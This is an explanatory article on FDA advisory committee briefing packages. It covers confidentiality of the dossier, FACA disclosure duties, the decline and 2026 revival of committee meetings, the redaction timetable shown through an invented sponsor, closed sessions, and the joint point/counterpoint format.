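# FDA advisory committee briefing documents: disclosure between the confidential dossier and the public summary

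## What FDA advisory committees are and where their documents fit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Before some of these decisions, it consults an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses the evidence in public and usually votes on one or more questions about the product. The members prepare by reading a briefing package, which normally consists of one document by the company seeking approval (the sponsor) and one by FDA staff. The FDA publishes both before the meeting.

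Most of what a sponsor sends the FDA never becomes public, and most of what FDA staff write about a product comes out only after the agency has decided. Briefing packages, which draw on the sponsor's file, are unusual because they make some of this material public before the decision.

### The application and why it is confidential

A sponsor that has finished its clinical trials files a new drug application, or NDA, for permission to sell a drug. For vaccines, cell therapies, antibodies and other products made from living material, it files a biologics license application instead. The full confidential file is called the dossier. *Content and format of an NDA*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), sets out what an NDA must contain. An application for a new chemical compound generally has a summary, five or six technical sections, tabulations of patient data,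 case report forms, samples of the drug and proposed labeling. The technical sections cover subjects such as manufacturing, animal studies, clinical results and statistics. Case report forms are the records that trial sites fill in for each patient, so the dossier includes details of individual patients' visits.

FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review this material, often rerunning the sponsor's analyses on the underlying data. The review usually takes between six months and a year. The FDA then either approves the product or sends the sponsor a complete response letter, which explains why it will not approve the application in its present form.

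Outsiders can read almost none of the dossier. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but the agency may withhold them on grounds listed in the law, called FOIA exemptions. The exemption that matters most for drugs covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, and the FDA's disclosure rules in the eCFR apply it to the agency's own records. Another exemption protects personal privacy, which applies to thousands of pages of patient records. Well before the application, while a drug is still in trials, the FDA does not confirm that the sponsor has permission to test it unless that fact is already public.

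Keeping the dossier confidential protects the sponsor's commercial interests. A competitor with the whole dossier could learn how to make the product, and might use trial data it had not paid for. But confidentiality also prevents outside scientists from checking the sponsor's claims against the data the FDA sees.

### The layers of disclosure

Several other records come between the dossier and a news item about a new drug. They appear here roughly from the fullest to the briefest.

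| Layer | Who writes it | When it appears | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier | Sponsor | At filing, with additions during the review | FDA staff |
| Briefing package | Sponsor and FDA staff, usually one document each | Before the committee meets, so before the decision | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
| Review documents | FDA staff | Normally after approval | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
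| Complete response letter | FDA | When the FDA declines to approve | The sponsor; since September 2025, also the public |
| Label | Sponsor, with wording that the FDA must approve | At approval, with later revisions | Anyone |
| Journal article | Trial investigators, often with the sponsor's employees | At any time, before or after the decision | Subscribers, or anyone if the article is free |
| Press release | Sponsor, sometimes the FDA | Soon after a trial result or a decision | Anyone |

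The review documents are the FDA staff's medical, statistical and other assessments of the dossier. They are detailed and often blunt, but the FDA normally releases them only after it approves a product. According to *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023), a study from Harvard Medical School, the FDA sometimes acknowledges a committee's recommendations in the documents it releases with an approval, but gives the committee no response if it does not approve the product.

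Complete response letters now fill part of that gap. Until 2025, an outsider who wanted one generally had to file a FOIA request. In September of that year, the FDA published 89 letters and promised to release new ones as it sends them, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. An earlier release contained letters that were already public in the files of drugs the FDA had since approved, according to *Recent And Upcoming FDA Advisory Committees*, a page from the trade publication Pink Sheet.

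The label is the official prescribing text, with the approved use, dose, warnings and a summary of the main trials. The sponsor and the FDA negotiate its wording, so a physician who reads it sees little of what they disagreed about. A journal article goes through peer review but not FDA review, so its authors choose which analyses to emphasize. The sponsor has even more freedom in a press release, which often describes a trial of several hundred patients in only a few paragraphs.

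### What an advisory committee is

The FDA began consulting outside experts in the 1960s. In 1962, Congress had told it to judge drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety, and, as Daval and Kesselheim recount, it did not have enough in-house expertise to do so. The work included reviewing thousands of drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. Today's committees descend from the panels that the FDA set up for this review through the National Academy of Sciences. From 1966 to 1970, those panels rated the effectiveness of more than 4,000 formulations, and the FDA used the ratings to take ineffective drugs off the market.

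Advisory committees had multiplied across the government since the Second World War, and legislators thought many of them wasteful and some of them a channel for improper influence on policy. Congress therefore passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972. Under the act, committees of outsiders that advise federal agencies must meet in public, with limited exceptions. Agencies must also make public the papers they give these committees, except for what a FOIA exemption protects.

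Briefing packages are public because of the second of those rules. In its guidance, the FDA reads the Act to mean that the papers should be available before or at the meeting "whenever practicable." Under a stricter FDA regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, written material becomes public when the committee receives it, with some exceptions.

Without FACA, a public meeting of experts may not produce a public record of the evidence, as the FDA's "expert panels" show. The FDA started holding these panels in 2025, on subjects such as talc, infant formula and antidepressants in pregnancy. FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the panels are not advisory committees and that FACA does not apply to them (GAO, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026). There had been six by February 2026, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*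 (Abrams, 2026), an account of changes to federal health committees from Public Citizen, a consumer group that often criticizes the FDA. At the July 2025 panel on hormone therapy for menopause, the public could not testify and had no background papers to read, and there were no conflict-of-interest statements for the panelists.

### How many committees there are, and what they cover

The FDA has 27 advisory committees, though some of its web pages give other numbers. *Committees and Meeting Materials*, which has evidently not been updated in years, gives 32. Another page gives 50 "committees and panels," which may be those 32 plus the 18 specialist panels of the medical devices committee. GAO put the number at "approximately 30."

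The FDA had 27 advisory committees in August 2026. The best current list is in a notice from that month, FDA's *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026). It names 26 committees, including the cancer drug committee that it renews, and omits the Gastrointestinal Drugs Advisory Committee, for which the FDA issued a separate notice. Two other sources lead to the same total. Abrams lists 33 committees, of which the government closed two in 2024 and four in 2025. The regulation itself, eCFR's *List of standing advisory committees*, had 30 entries in August 2026, but three were for committees that no longer existed. The FDA marks two of the 27 as administratively inactive, one on mammography standards and one on risk communication.

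Fifteen of the committees advise on drugs. Most cover a field of medicine, such as cancer, psychiatry, infectious disease, or the heart and kidneys. A few cover subjects that span several fields, such as nonprescription drugs or drug safety. Three more committees cover vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. Five cover medical devices, digital health and radiation, and the remaining four cover tobacco, pediatrics, risk communication and the FDA's own science.

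FDA advisory committees are small operations. The FDA puts the annual cost of the cancer drug committee, which has at least thirteen voting members, at $286,942, including about $39,000 in pay for members. *Advisory Committee; Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026) puts the annual cost of the endocrine and metabolic committee, which has a core of at least six members, at about $99,000. These sums are very small compared with the cost of a large clinical trial, but they exclude sponsors' spending on meeting preparation and much of FDA reviewers' time.

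### A vote is advice

The FDA considers an advisory committee's discussion and vote but makes the decision itself. On June 28, 2023, the endocrine and metabolic committee considered palovarotene, a drug for a rare disease in which bone grows where it should not. Most members voted that the drug worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks, and the FDA approved it seven weeks later. The agency can also decide against a committee's vote, as it did in 2021 when it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after a meeting at which no member had voted in favor.

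Some votes are about one possible weakness in the evidence rather than the product as a whole. In May 2025 the cancer drug committee considered glofitamab, a treatment for an aggressive lymphoma, whose main trial had produced different results in Asian and non-Asian regions. The FDA reports that members voted eight to one that the trial's population and results did not apply to the US patients for whom the sponsor wanted approval. After a vote like this, the agency still has to decide how much the weakness matters.

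### Between the dossier and the public summary

A briefing package contains far less than the dossier. It summarizes patient data that readers cannot obtain and reanalyze, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows some information in an application to be discussed in open session without any further release. The package still contains much more than a label or a press release because it has to give a group of specialists enough information to debate the evidence.

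The first is timing, because the package comes out before the FDA decides. A statistician who spots a flaw in an analysis, or a patient who thinks the reviewers have undervalued a benefit, can still raise the point. George Tidmarsh, who headed the FDA's drug center in September 2025, told KFF Health News that committee meetings on individual drugs "are redundant" now that the FDA publishes its complete response letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, replied that a letter explains a rejection after the fact, whereas a meeting lets people comment before the agency decides. Lurie's argument is stronger, because people cannot contribute to a decision that has already been made, and the FDA never issues such a letter for a drug it approves on the first attempt.

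Briefing documents also put the regulator's criticism next to the company's case. The sponsor argues for approval in its document, while FDA reviewers go over the same trials in theirs and set out their doubts, perhaps that an endpoint may not reflect how patients feel or that a result depends on how the analysts handled missing data. Readers can compare the two accounts point by point. A label, by contrast, is a single agreed text, and review documents contain the FDA's side but are normally published after the decision. If the FDA turned down a drug before September 2025, the briefing package could well be the only detailed FDA analysis the public ever saw.

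All of this depends on there being a meeting. The FDA decides most applications without one, and for those products no briefing package exists.

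## Who decides whether a committee meets

The FDA has complete discretion over whether to send a drug or biologic to an advisory committee, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. That decision also determines whether anyone outside the agency gets a briefing package to read. The review division, the FDA team that handles the application, usually decides, and it can call a meeting at any stage of the review or after the product has gone on sale (Relias Media, *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*).

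KFF Health News reported that the FDA tends to call a committee for an important new type of medicine, or when patients badly want a drug that may not do much for them. Reshma Ramachandran, a Yale physician who studies the agency, told the news service that committees also often help settle disagreements among FDA staff. Senior officials can also cancel a meeting, as Vinay Prasad did when he ran the FDA's center for vaccines and other biologics. That meeting, planned for July 2025, was about a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics.

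### The refer-or-explain rule

Congress has attached one general condition to this discretion, in a 2007 provision at title 21, section 355(s), of the U.S. Code (2020). Before approving a drug that contains no active ingredient it has approved before, the FDA must either refer the drug to an advisory committee for review at a meeting or give, in its letter to the sponsor, "a summary of the reasons" why it did not.

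The statute constrains the FDA only weakly. It does not define what counts as a good reason for skipping a meeting, and no one else has to accept the reason the agency gives. The duty to hold a meeting or explain why there was none applies only before an approval, so the FDA can reject a new drug without doing either. The rule also does not cover new uses of drugs already on the market.

Congress was stricter about opioids. A 2016 law required the FDA to refer a new opioid to an advisory committee unless the agency itself found that a meeting was scientifically unnecessary and not in the interest of public health, and sent its rationale to two congressional committees.

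### Fewer meetings since 2010

Over the following decade, the FDA came to explain why it had not referred a drug to a committee far more often than it made a referral. *Unwanted Advice?*, a 2022 *Health Affairs* study by Daval, Kesselheim and their Harvard colleague Ameet Sarpatwari, measured the change by checking which of the 482 new drugs and biologics approved by the FDA from 2010 to 2021 had first gone to a committee. Only 114 (24%) had, according to Craven (2022) in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade*.

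The share was 55% in 2010 and 59% in 2011, but only 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021, according to Carome (2022) in the Public Citizen column *Outrage of the Month*. Other accounts of the study describe the same decline from different starting years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* starts from the 55% in 2010, while Craven starts from the 59% in 2011.

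These percentages cover only approved drugs, so they exclude any that a committee reviewed and the FDA then rejected. The share could also fall because approvals rose while the number of meetings stayed the same.

The number of meetings also fell. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) reviewed the minutes of the FDA's human drug committees for the same twelve years and found 409 meetings. The yearly total fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on approving a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021.

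If anything, the counting rules overstate the number of meetings in the later years. Two drugs discussed on one day count as two meetings, and a single 2021 meeting with six votes on withdrawing cancer uses counts as six. Counting that meeting once would lower the 2021 total to 13. The count excludes vaccine and device committees.

The decline may have started earlier. The consulting firm McKinsey counted 543 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2010, or about 54 a year, more than Daval and colleagues found in any later year. The two groups may have counted double sessions differently, so the comparison is rough.

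Nobody has established why the FDA cut back. Daval and colleagues suggest that the agency may have become more selective, that preparing for meetings takes a lot of work, or that the agency now relies more on its own reviewers and on industry experts. They also consider the pandemic but doubt that it explains much, since the FDA could easily hold meetings online.

*Unwanted Advice?* proposes that the FDA publish criteria for referral. The public could then compare each decision with a standard set in advance, and companies would know when to expect a meeting. Daval and Kesselheim's later report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government lists consistency in which issues go to committees as one factor that makes expert advice effective.

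By 2024 the FDA's drug center had "all but stopped holding meetings," according to Citeline's *US FDA Wants Advice About Advisory Committees*, a commentary on the agency's plan for a public session on improving the committees. AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service, reported that Robert Califf, then the commissioner, said the agency wanted "more Advisory Committees but less voting."

### The retreat of 2025

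Marty Makary, who became commissioner in spring 2025, had once argued for more meetings. In early 2022 he called it "a slap in the face to science" that the FDA had approved covid boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee. Soon after he took over, the agency had trouble holding any meetings. Layoffs removed most of the staff who organized them in the drug and biologics centers, though the FDA called some back, according to Citeline's *Recent And Upcoming FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*.

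In September 2025 Tidmarsh, the head of the drug center, told two audiences in one week that the FDA "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. He said he did not think the panels were needed and that they took a tremendous amount of work for both the company and the agency. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2025) also reported the statement.

It is unclear to what extent this was ever policy. The FDA and its parent department did not respond when KFF Health News asked them to elaborate. Tidmarsh later appeared to back away from the comments in an interview, and he resigned in early November during an inquiry into his personal conduct, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies nevertheless described the September statement as a decision to phase out meetings on individual applications.

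Two counts of advisory committee meetings in 2025 both come to seven, but they measure different things. KFF Health News counted seven meetings, not limited to drugs, between Trump's return to office in January and September, against 22 in the same period a year earlier. Jefferies, whose figures BioSpace published, counted seven in the whole of 2025, against an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024 and five in 2020. Jefferies appears to have counted applications rather than days, since one session of the cancer drug committee in May accounted for four of the seven. It also used a much narrower definition than Daval and colleagues, who found 18 meetings in 2020. Both counts show a steep fall, but the 22 from KFF Health News is not comparable with the 12 from Jefferies.

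The FDA then went nine months without a meeting on a drug application. In July 2025 a committee voted ten to one that the sponsors of Rexulti, an antipsychotic, had not shown that it worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The next such meeting was on April 30, 2026, according to McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. The vaccine committee still met during this gap, in October 2025 and March 2026, to discuss which strains the coming season's vaccines should target.

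Tidmarsh's views cannot explain the whole gap, which began two months before he spoke and lasted almost six months after he resigned. Kristina Capiak, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, told BioSpace that short staffing, tighter limits on experts with industry ties, and constant changes of leadership had probably contributed. The drug center had gone through five heads in 16 months. Genevieve Kanter, a public policy researcher at the University of Southern California, told KFF Health News that the FDA might be trying to free itself from accountability to outside experts and the public.

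Meanwhile, the FDA was holding its "expert panels." Two of them in summer 2025, one on the use of common antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause, drew particular criticism as one-sided. Makary wanted to remove the boxed warning on hormone therapy, and KFF Health News reported that he had packed that panel with people who agreed with him. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the nonprofit National Center for Health Research and attended the event, said the organizers "didn't want to hear from anyone who disagreed with them."

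### The return in 2026

On April 30, 2026, the cancer drug committee considered two applications from AstraZeneca. It voted six to three against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, and seven to one for a new use of Truqap in prostate cancer. Rob Albarano, another Arthur D. Little consultant, called the meeting "a restart in a narrow sense" and said it was too early to speak of a lasting change.

In June 2026 the vaccine committee unanimously backed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, which the FDA had briefly refused to review in February, BioSpace reported. In July a panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence for them (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The FDA also scheduled two meetings that month on products it had previously rejected, including the Capricor therapy. In September advisers supported a blood test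 that screens for many cancers at once (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing*). Counts of 2026 meetings will vary because those limited to drug applications would leave out the peptides and the blood test.

New leadership probably explains part of this revival. Prasad left at the end of April and Makary resigned in May. Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner, promised more advisory committee meetings when he met rare disease groups on June 3, according to The FDA Group, a consulting firm. Nicholas Richardson, a former FDA official, told BioSpace that the July meetings resulted directly from the change. But the April meeting took place while Makary was still commissioner, so the revival had begun before he left.

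On September 30 the FDA announced a nationwide drive to recruit committee members. It published one notice seeking scientific and technical experts for every committee with current or expected vacancies, and another seeking consumer representatives. The vacancies ranged from oncology and neurology to medical devices. The agency has also said its endocrine and metabolic committee will meet before the end of 2026.

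Diamantas has since resigned, effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). His replacement is Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide who has held the acting post before, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Brenner can keep or drop Diamantas's promise, because the refer-or-explain rule allows either.

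### Can rejection letters replace meetings?

Tidmarsh thought a meeting on a single drug was useful mainly because it let the public see how the FDA worked. On that view, if published complete response letters do the same, the hours companies and reviewers spend preparing are hard to justify. He wanted committees to instead discuss questions that affect many products, such as which outcomes to measure in trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

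His critics think meetings also improve the decision. Califf told KFF Health News that it is "extremely useful" for people inside the FDA to learn what other experts think before they decide. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who teaches bioethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, said experts might ask a question neither the company nor the FDA had thought of, and that the public has few other chances to comment. Lurie pointed out that a letter comes too late for any of this.

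Their claim is plausible but hard to prove. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the committee votes that Daval and colleagues studied, which might mean that the advisers often persuaded the agency. As the researchers point out, the advisers might equally have been good at predicting what the FDA would do anyway, or the FDA might have organized the committees to favor the result it wanted.

Rejection letters disclose less than meetings do for most of the drugs that committees discuss, contrary to Tidmarsh's argument. In the same study, 215 meetings on new drugs ended in a clear vote for or against approval, and the FDA approved the drug within a year in 135 of those cases. Among approved drugs that had won their vote, half were approved within 74 days, which leaves little time for a rejection and a second review. Most of these drugs would therefore have had no rejection letter after the meeting.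 Publishing letters also would not have revealed the doubts about aducanumab before the FDA approved it.

Published rejection letters have also been a poor substitute for committee meetings on drugs the FDA did reject. After Prasad canceled the Capricor meeting, the agency rejected the therapy and published its letter, and the company published a reply. Ramachandran thought a committee could have weighed the risks and benefits in a calmer, less political setting. A year later the FDA put the product before a committee after all. It did the same for a melanoma treatment from Replimune that it had rejected twice, and it promised a meeting on eye drops from Sydnexis after the company appealed a rejection. New trial data and new officials contributed to these reversals, so they don't by themselves show that letters are inadequate, but the FDA evidently did not think a letter had settled the matter.

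Letters do have a clear advantage in coverage, because every rejection comes with one, whereas the FDA may hold only a handful of meetings in a year. Ramachandran and other critics of Tidmarsh's plan praised the decision to release the letters.

Tidmarsh was also right that committees could do more on general questions. Patient groups asked for the same thing at the June 2026 meeting with Diamantas, Pink Sheet reported. But the FDA had let most of that work lapse well before Tidmarsh arrived. Drug committees held 14 meetings without a vote on any regulatory action in 2011, but only one in 2021. These meetings typically covered matters such as trial design or how to approve a whole class of drugs.

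## How a briefing package is written, redacted and published

After the FDA tells a sponsor that its product is going to an advisory committee, the two have about eleven weeks to write the briefing package and decide which parts the public may read. They follow FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (August 2008), a guidance document that the agency has not revised since and still listed in its *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents* in June 2026. Some of the text is dated, such as the offer of paper copies in a reading room in Rockville, Maryland, but the FDA still uses the deadlines.

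The guidance is not binding, and a sponsor can propose another approach that satisfies the law. The duty to publish, however, comes from FACA.

### The duty to publish

The duty to publish comes from section 10(b) of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress moved within the federal code in 2022. U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) lists reports, working papers, drafts and studies among the documents that agencies must make public. The statute sets no deadline and leaves unclear whether a reader must first file a FOIA request.

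A federal appeals court settled both points in *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1992). A reporter for *Food Chemical News*, a food safety newsletter, had asked for two draft reports before a meeting of a committee that advised on the FDA's operations. An official refused and referred such requests to the department's Freedom of Information office. Judge Harry Edwards wrote for the court that agencies must make committee papers available without a request, except those they reasonably claim are exempt, and must do so before or on the day of the meeting whenever practicable. He reasoned that open meetings would be meaningless if the public could not follow the discussion. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees across the government, quotes the ruling in its advice to agencies, *Public Access to Records (FACA)*.

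This was harder to apply to drug committees because the FDA's regulations kept most of an unapproved application confidential. In January 1999, Public Citizen sued the agency for access before each meeting to the materials that committee members receive. The docket for *Public Citizen Heal. v. FDA* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1999) shows that the drug company Searle and the industry's trade association joined the case as defendants. The FDA and Public Citizen settled the FACA claim in two steps, in July and September 1999. Pink Sheet's *Public Citizen/FDA Settlement Will Speed Access To Advisory Committee Info* reported that the July agreement promised access on or before the day of the meeting.

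The FDA then issued a short guidance, *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees*, which applied the same timing to drug committee meetings from January 1, 2000. The agency's drug regulations gave it some discretion to release information about a pending application, and it committed to using that discretion in line with FACA. According to Public Citizen's *After Being Pressured, FDA Posts Committee Materials on Web Well in Advance* (2001), the settlement required the FDA to release the documents 24 hours before a meeting. The Tan Sheet's *FDA Aims To Boost Transparency Through Earlier Release Of Panel Materials* reported that a later draft guidance doubled the lead time to two business days. The 2008 guidance kept that figure.

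Because the settlement's disclosure rule covered only what the committee saw, it also gave the FDA a reason to send its advisers less information. In October 1999 Nancy Smith, an FDA official, said the agency would ask committees more specific questions so that it could give them less information from each application, Pink Sheet reported.

### What the FDA releases and what it withholds

The guidance has one list of material the FDA will normally release and another of material it will normally withhold. The main entries are arranged by subject below.

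| Subject | Normally released | Normally withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Summaries and analyses of safety and effectiveness, including adverse reactions | Raw data |
| Animal and laboratory studies | Summaries of safety and effectiveness data | Raw data |
| Trial methods | Protocols, statistical plans and analyses | |
| The product | A general description, of the kind found in labeling | Formulation that is not in the labeling; technical details outside the meeting's agenda |
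| Manufacturing | | Processes and quality control |
| The business | Anything the sponsor has already made public | Suppliers, customers, production costs, inventory, product failure rates |
| Individuals | | Anything that would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy |

Both lists have exceptions. A sponsor can withhold a normally releasable item from the public version by showing that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

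The FDA uses "raw data" to mean a complete set of patient records or of tables with a line for each patient. A summary may describe what happened to one patient if this does not invade the patient's privacy. Outsiders can therefore read about a worrying death in a trial but can't recalculate the death rate under different assumptions.

Some of the material in the middle column, such as a trial protocol, may be confidential commercial information earlier in a drug's development. The FDA gives two reasons for releasing it when a committee meets. First, the members often cannot judge safety and effectiveness without it. Second, committees and sponsors routinely discuss such material in open session, so a company whose product goes to a committee knows to expect this. The FDA does not extend this treatment to information that has no bearing on the meeting's questions.

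FDA's 1999 draft on procedures for drug committees, *Disclosing Information Provided to Advisory Committees*, explains why the agency distinguishes summaries from full reports. A competitor might use a full report to support its own application but could not use a summary that way.

### The timetable

The deadlines are set in business days before the meeting, counting only days when the FDA is open. They depend on whether the sponsor claims that any part of its document is exempt from disclosure.

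In an invented example, a company called Alder has applied to sell a slow-release gout tablet, and the committee will meet on Wednesday, May 12, 2027. No federal holiday falls in the preceding eleven weeks, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Business days before | Date | If Alder claims no secrets | If Alder claims secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Feb. 24 | FDA tells Alder about the meeting | Same |
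| 42 | March 15 | Alder is still writing | Alder submits a full and a redacted version |
| 34 | March 25 | Alder is still writing | FDA responds to the proposed redactions |
| 28 | April 2 | Alder is still writing | FDA makes its final decision on them |
| 22 | April 12 | Alder submits its document | Alder submits the final version or versions |
| 21 to 14 | April 13–22 | FDA sends both parties' full documents to members, and the public version of its own document to Alder | Same |
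| 13 to 9 | April 23–29 | Alder may object to disclosures in the FDA's document | Same |
| 7 | May 3 | FDA rules on any objections and sends both documents for posting | Same |
| 2 | May 10 | FDA has posted both documents | Same |

On February 24 the FDA explains what the meeting will focus on and may suggest what Alder should include in its briefing document. Alder then starts writing. According to *The Debrief on Briefing Documents*, published by the consulting firm 3D Communications, a document for a new drug usually covers the disease, existing treatments, the development program, the main trial results, side effects, plans for managing risks and a conclusion on benefits and risks. The firm recommends an executive summary of 10 to 15 pages and two mock meetings to test the draft. It also tells sponsors never to include data the FDA has not yet seen.

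Suppose that Alder wants the committee to see two things it considers secret: the recipe for the tablet's coating, which controls how fast the drug dissolves, and a table of kidney side effects at each dose. In that case, its document is due on March 15, less than three weeks after the FDA's notice. Alder submits one complete version and one with its proposed deletions, and explains in detail why each passage is exempt. The FDA suggests that sponsors also tell readers how much they have removed, for example "five pages."

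The FDA replies on March 25. It agrees to withhold the recipe, which is formulation information, but not the kidney table, which summarizes safety data the committee will discuss. The two sides have a week to argue before the FDA makes its final decision on April 2. After that, Alder may remove material from the document but not add any.

Alder could avoid all of this by leaving out the recipe and accepting that the kidney table will be public. It would then submit a single document, marked for public release, on April 12. The FDA would check it for completeness and for breaches of patients' privacy, but not for trade secrets, so any left in would be Alder's responsibility.

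The later deadline gives Alder four more weeks to write, and the FDA openly offers this extra time as an incentive to claim no secrets. The agency also benefits, because it has less to redact and because a document written closer to the meeting is more likely to address the issues that reviewers raise. The FDA's 1999 draft also proposed a penalty for sponsors that claimed secrets about a drug under priority review, the agency's faster track. By making the claim, they would be agreeing to two extra months of review. The 2008 guidance does not include this penalty.

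The incentive probably makes packages more readable. But a package with no redactions can still be incomplete, because the sponsor may have left out confidential information from the start. The 1999 draft required sponsors to explain why the committee needed each item they claimed was secret, whereas the FDA now asks them only to explain why the item is exempt from disclosure.

If a sponsor such as Alder submits its document late, the FDA does not intend to send it to the committee members, who would then prepare from the agency's document alone. The FDA also tells sponsors to leave out promotional claims and can post a correction on its website if a document includes one. It publishes each sponsor's document with a notice that the agency does not necessarily agree with the contents.

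### Disputes over redactions

After the FDA's final decision on April 2, Alder has three options for the kidney table. It can accept the decision and submit two final versions, with only the recipe missing from the public one. It can remove the table from both versions. Or it can ask a federal court to stop the FDA from releasing the table. Under the guidance, if the two sides agree that nothing is exempt, the sponsor submits one fully public version.

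If the table were removed from Alder's document, neither the committee nor the public would see it there. This might not achieve much, since FDA reviewers have the whole dossier and can put the same figures in their own document. Alder could object again when it received the public version of that document, and go to court again.

A lawsuit would keep the disputed information out of public view while the case continued, but the FDA might postpone the meeting until the court ruled. A sponsor waiting for approval of its drug has little to gain from that delay, so the FDA probably has an advantage in these disputes even when the sponsor has a reasonable legal argument.

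Alder can object to the FDA's document only on the grounds that information in it is confidential. The company has no right to have the reviewers' criticism softened. But it can read that criticism by April 22 at the latest, at least twelve business days before the public, and use the time to prepare its answers for the meeting.

### What members may discuss, and when a session closes

Members receive both documents unredacted, so they would read Alder's coating recipe. The FDA identifies the exempt passages for them and warns them in writing not to discuss those passages in open session.

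The sponsor also has to keep confidential material out of the open part of the meeting. If Alder persuades the FDA that the recipe is confidential, Alder should not discuss it there. The FDA also warns sponsors that they will have difficulty claiming an exemption from disclosure for anything they plan to present publicly. This stops a company from withholding a result from the published document and then presenting only the favorable part at the meeting.

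If members need to discuss the recipe, the FDA can close part of the meeting but not all of it, under the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw. The commissioner must decide in writing, with the agreement of the agency's chief counsel, that the closure is lawful and necessary. The FDA must announce the reasons in its public notice of the meeting and keep the closed portion as short as possible.

The commissioner may ordinarily close a portion for any of four purposes:

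- to review trade secrets or confidential commercial information
- to discuss internal drafts whose early release would significantly impede the agency's work
- to consider law enforcement files
- to protect personal privacy

The commissioner ordinarily may not close a session on already public information about a drug. The discussion in which members form their advice ordinarily must also stay open, unless it independently qualifies for closure. Even when part of a meeting is closed, data that a sponsor can present as a releasable summary belong in the open part, according to FindLaw's *Portions of advisory committee meetings*. As an exception, an open topic may move into the closed portion if the committee cannot separate it from confidential matters.

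The regulation also limits who may stay in the room. A session on Alder's recipe could include the voting members, a consumer representative who serves as a special government employee, FDA staff and consultants whom the chair invites, and the people presenting the information. The committee's nonvoting industry representative, who might work for a competitor, is not on the list. If FDA officials knowingly admit anyone who is not entitled to attend, the session becomes open to everybody. The agency keeps a transcript of each closed portion, which stays confidential under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

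### The combined briefing document

When the company and the FDA write separate documents, members read two descriptions of the same trial and have to compare them to find the disagreements. The FDA's cancer center has tried to fix this by putting both positions in a single document. It first tested the format at a meeting on December 17, 2019, and by December 2024 had used it for 13 products or topics at eight meetings, according to FDA's *Project Point/Counterpoint*.

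The FDA (2024) set out the procedure in a guidance that it still listed as a draft in July 2026. The sponsor explains its position on each issue in its sections of a template, which can run to 35 pages, plus up to 20 pages of appendices. FDA reviewers then add their assessment of each issue in separate sections, without editing the sponsor's text. The sponsor does not see the FDA's sections until the document is final. The two sides do not discuss the draft document, though either can issue corrections or additions later.

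Those restrictions are partly a response to aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug, for which the FDA and the company had also produced a single document. Citeline's *Point/Counterpoint* described the new guidance as an apparent attempt to distinguish the cancer format from the aducanumab document. It also reported that Caleb Alexander, a former member of the committee that reviewed aducanumab, considers joint documents risky. Richard Pazdur, who then ran the cancer center, wanted the joint format to become standard for cancer meetings. Most of the drug center's other offices seemed likely to keep separate documents.

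The main danger in a joint document is that FDA staff and the sponsor might negotiate a shared account of the evidence. The cancer procedure deals with this reasonably well, since neither side can change the other's words. The format is an improvement for outside readers because the FDA's reply appears beside each of the sponsor's arguments. The shorter length suits members with limited time but leaves less room for the detailed tables that specialists want.

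Sponsors have less reason to like the combined format. Nathan Gede, a consultant at 3D Communications, attributed their possible reluctance to the submission deadline, the length and the review format, according to Citeline's *To Join Or Not To Join*. The sponsor's sections are due at least eight weeks before the meeting, which for Alder would be March 17. A company that chose this format would lose almost all the extra writing time it could otherwise gain by claiming nothing as confidential.

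### Is two days enough?

Alder's committee would have the documents for about three to four weeks, while the public might have only Monday and Tuesday before a Wednesday meeting. The FDA must announce a meeting at least 15 calendar days in advance and usually does so two or three months before, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committee Freeze Raises Concerns Of Delayed, More Controversial Approvals*. For the July 29, 2026 meeting on Capricor's cell therapy, the FDA (2026) gave three weeks' notice and opened a docket for written comments, but commenters can't respond to the reviewers' analysis until they have seen it.

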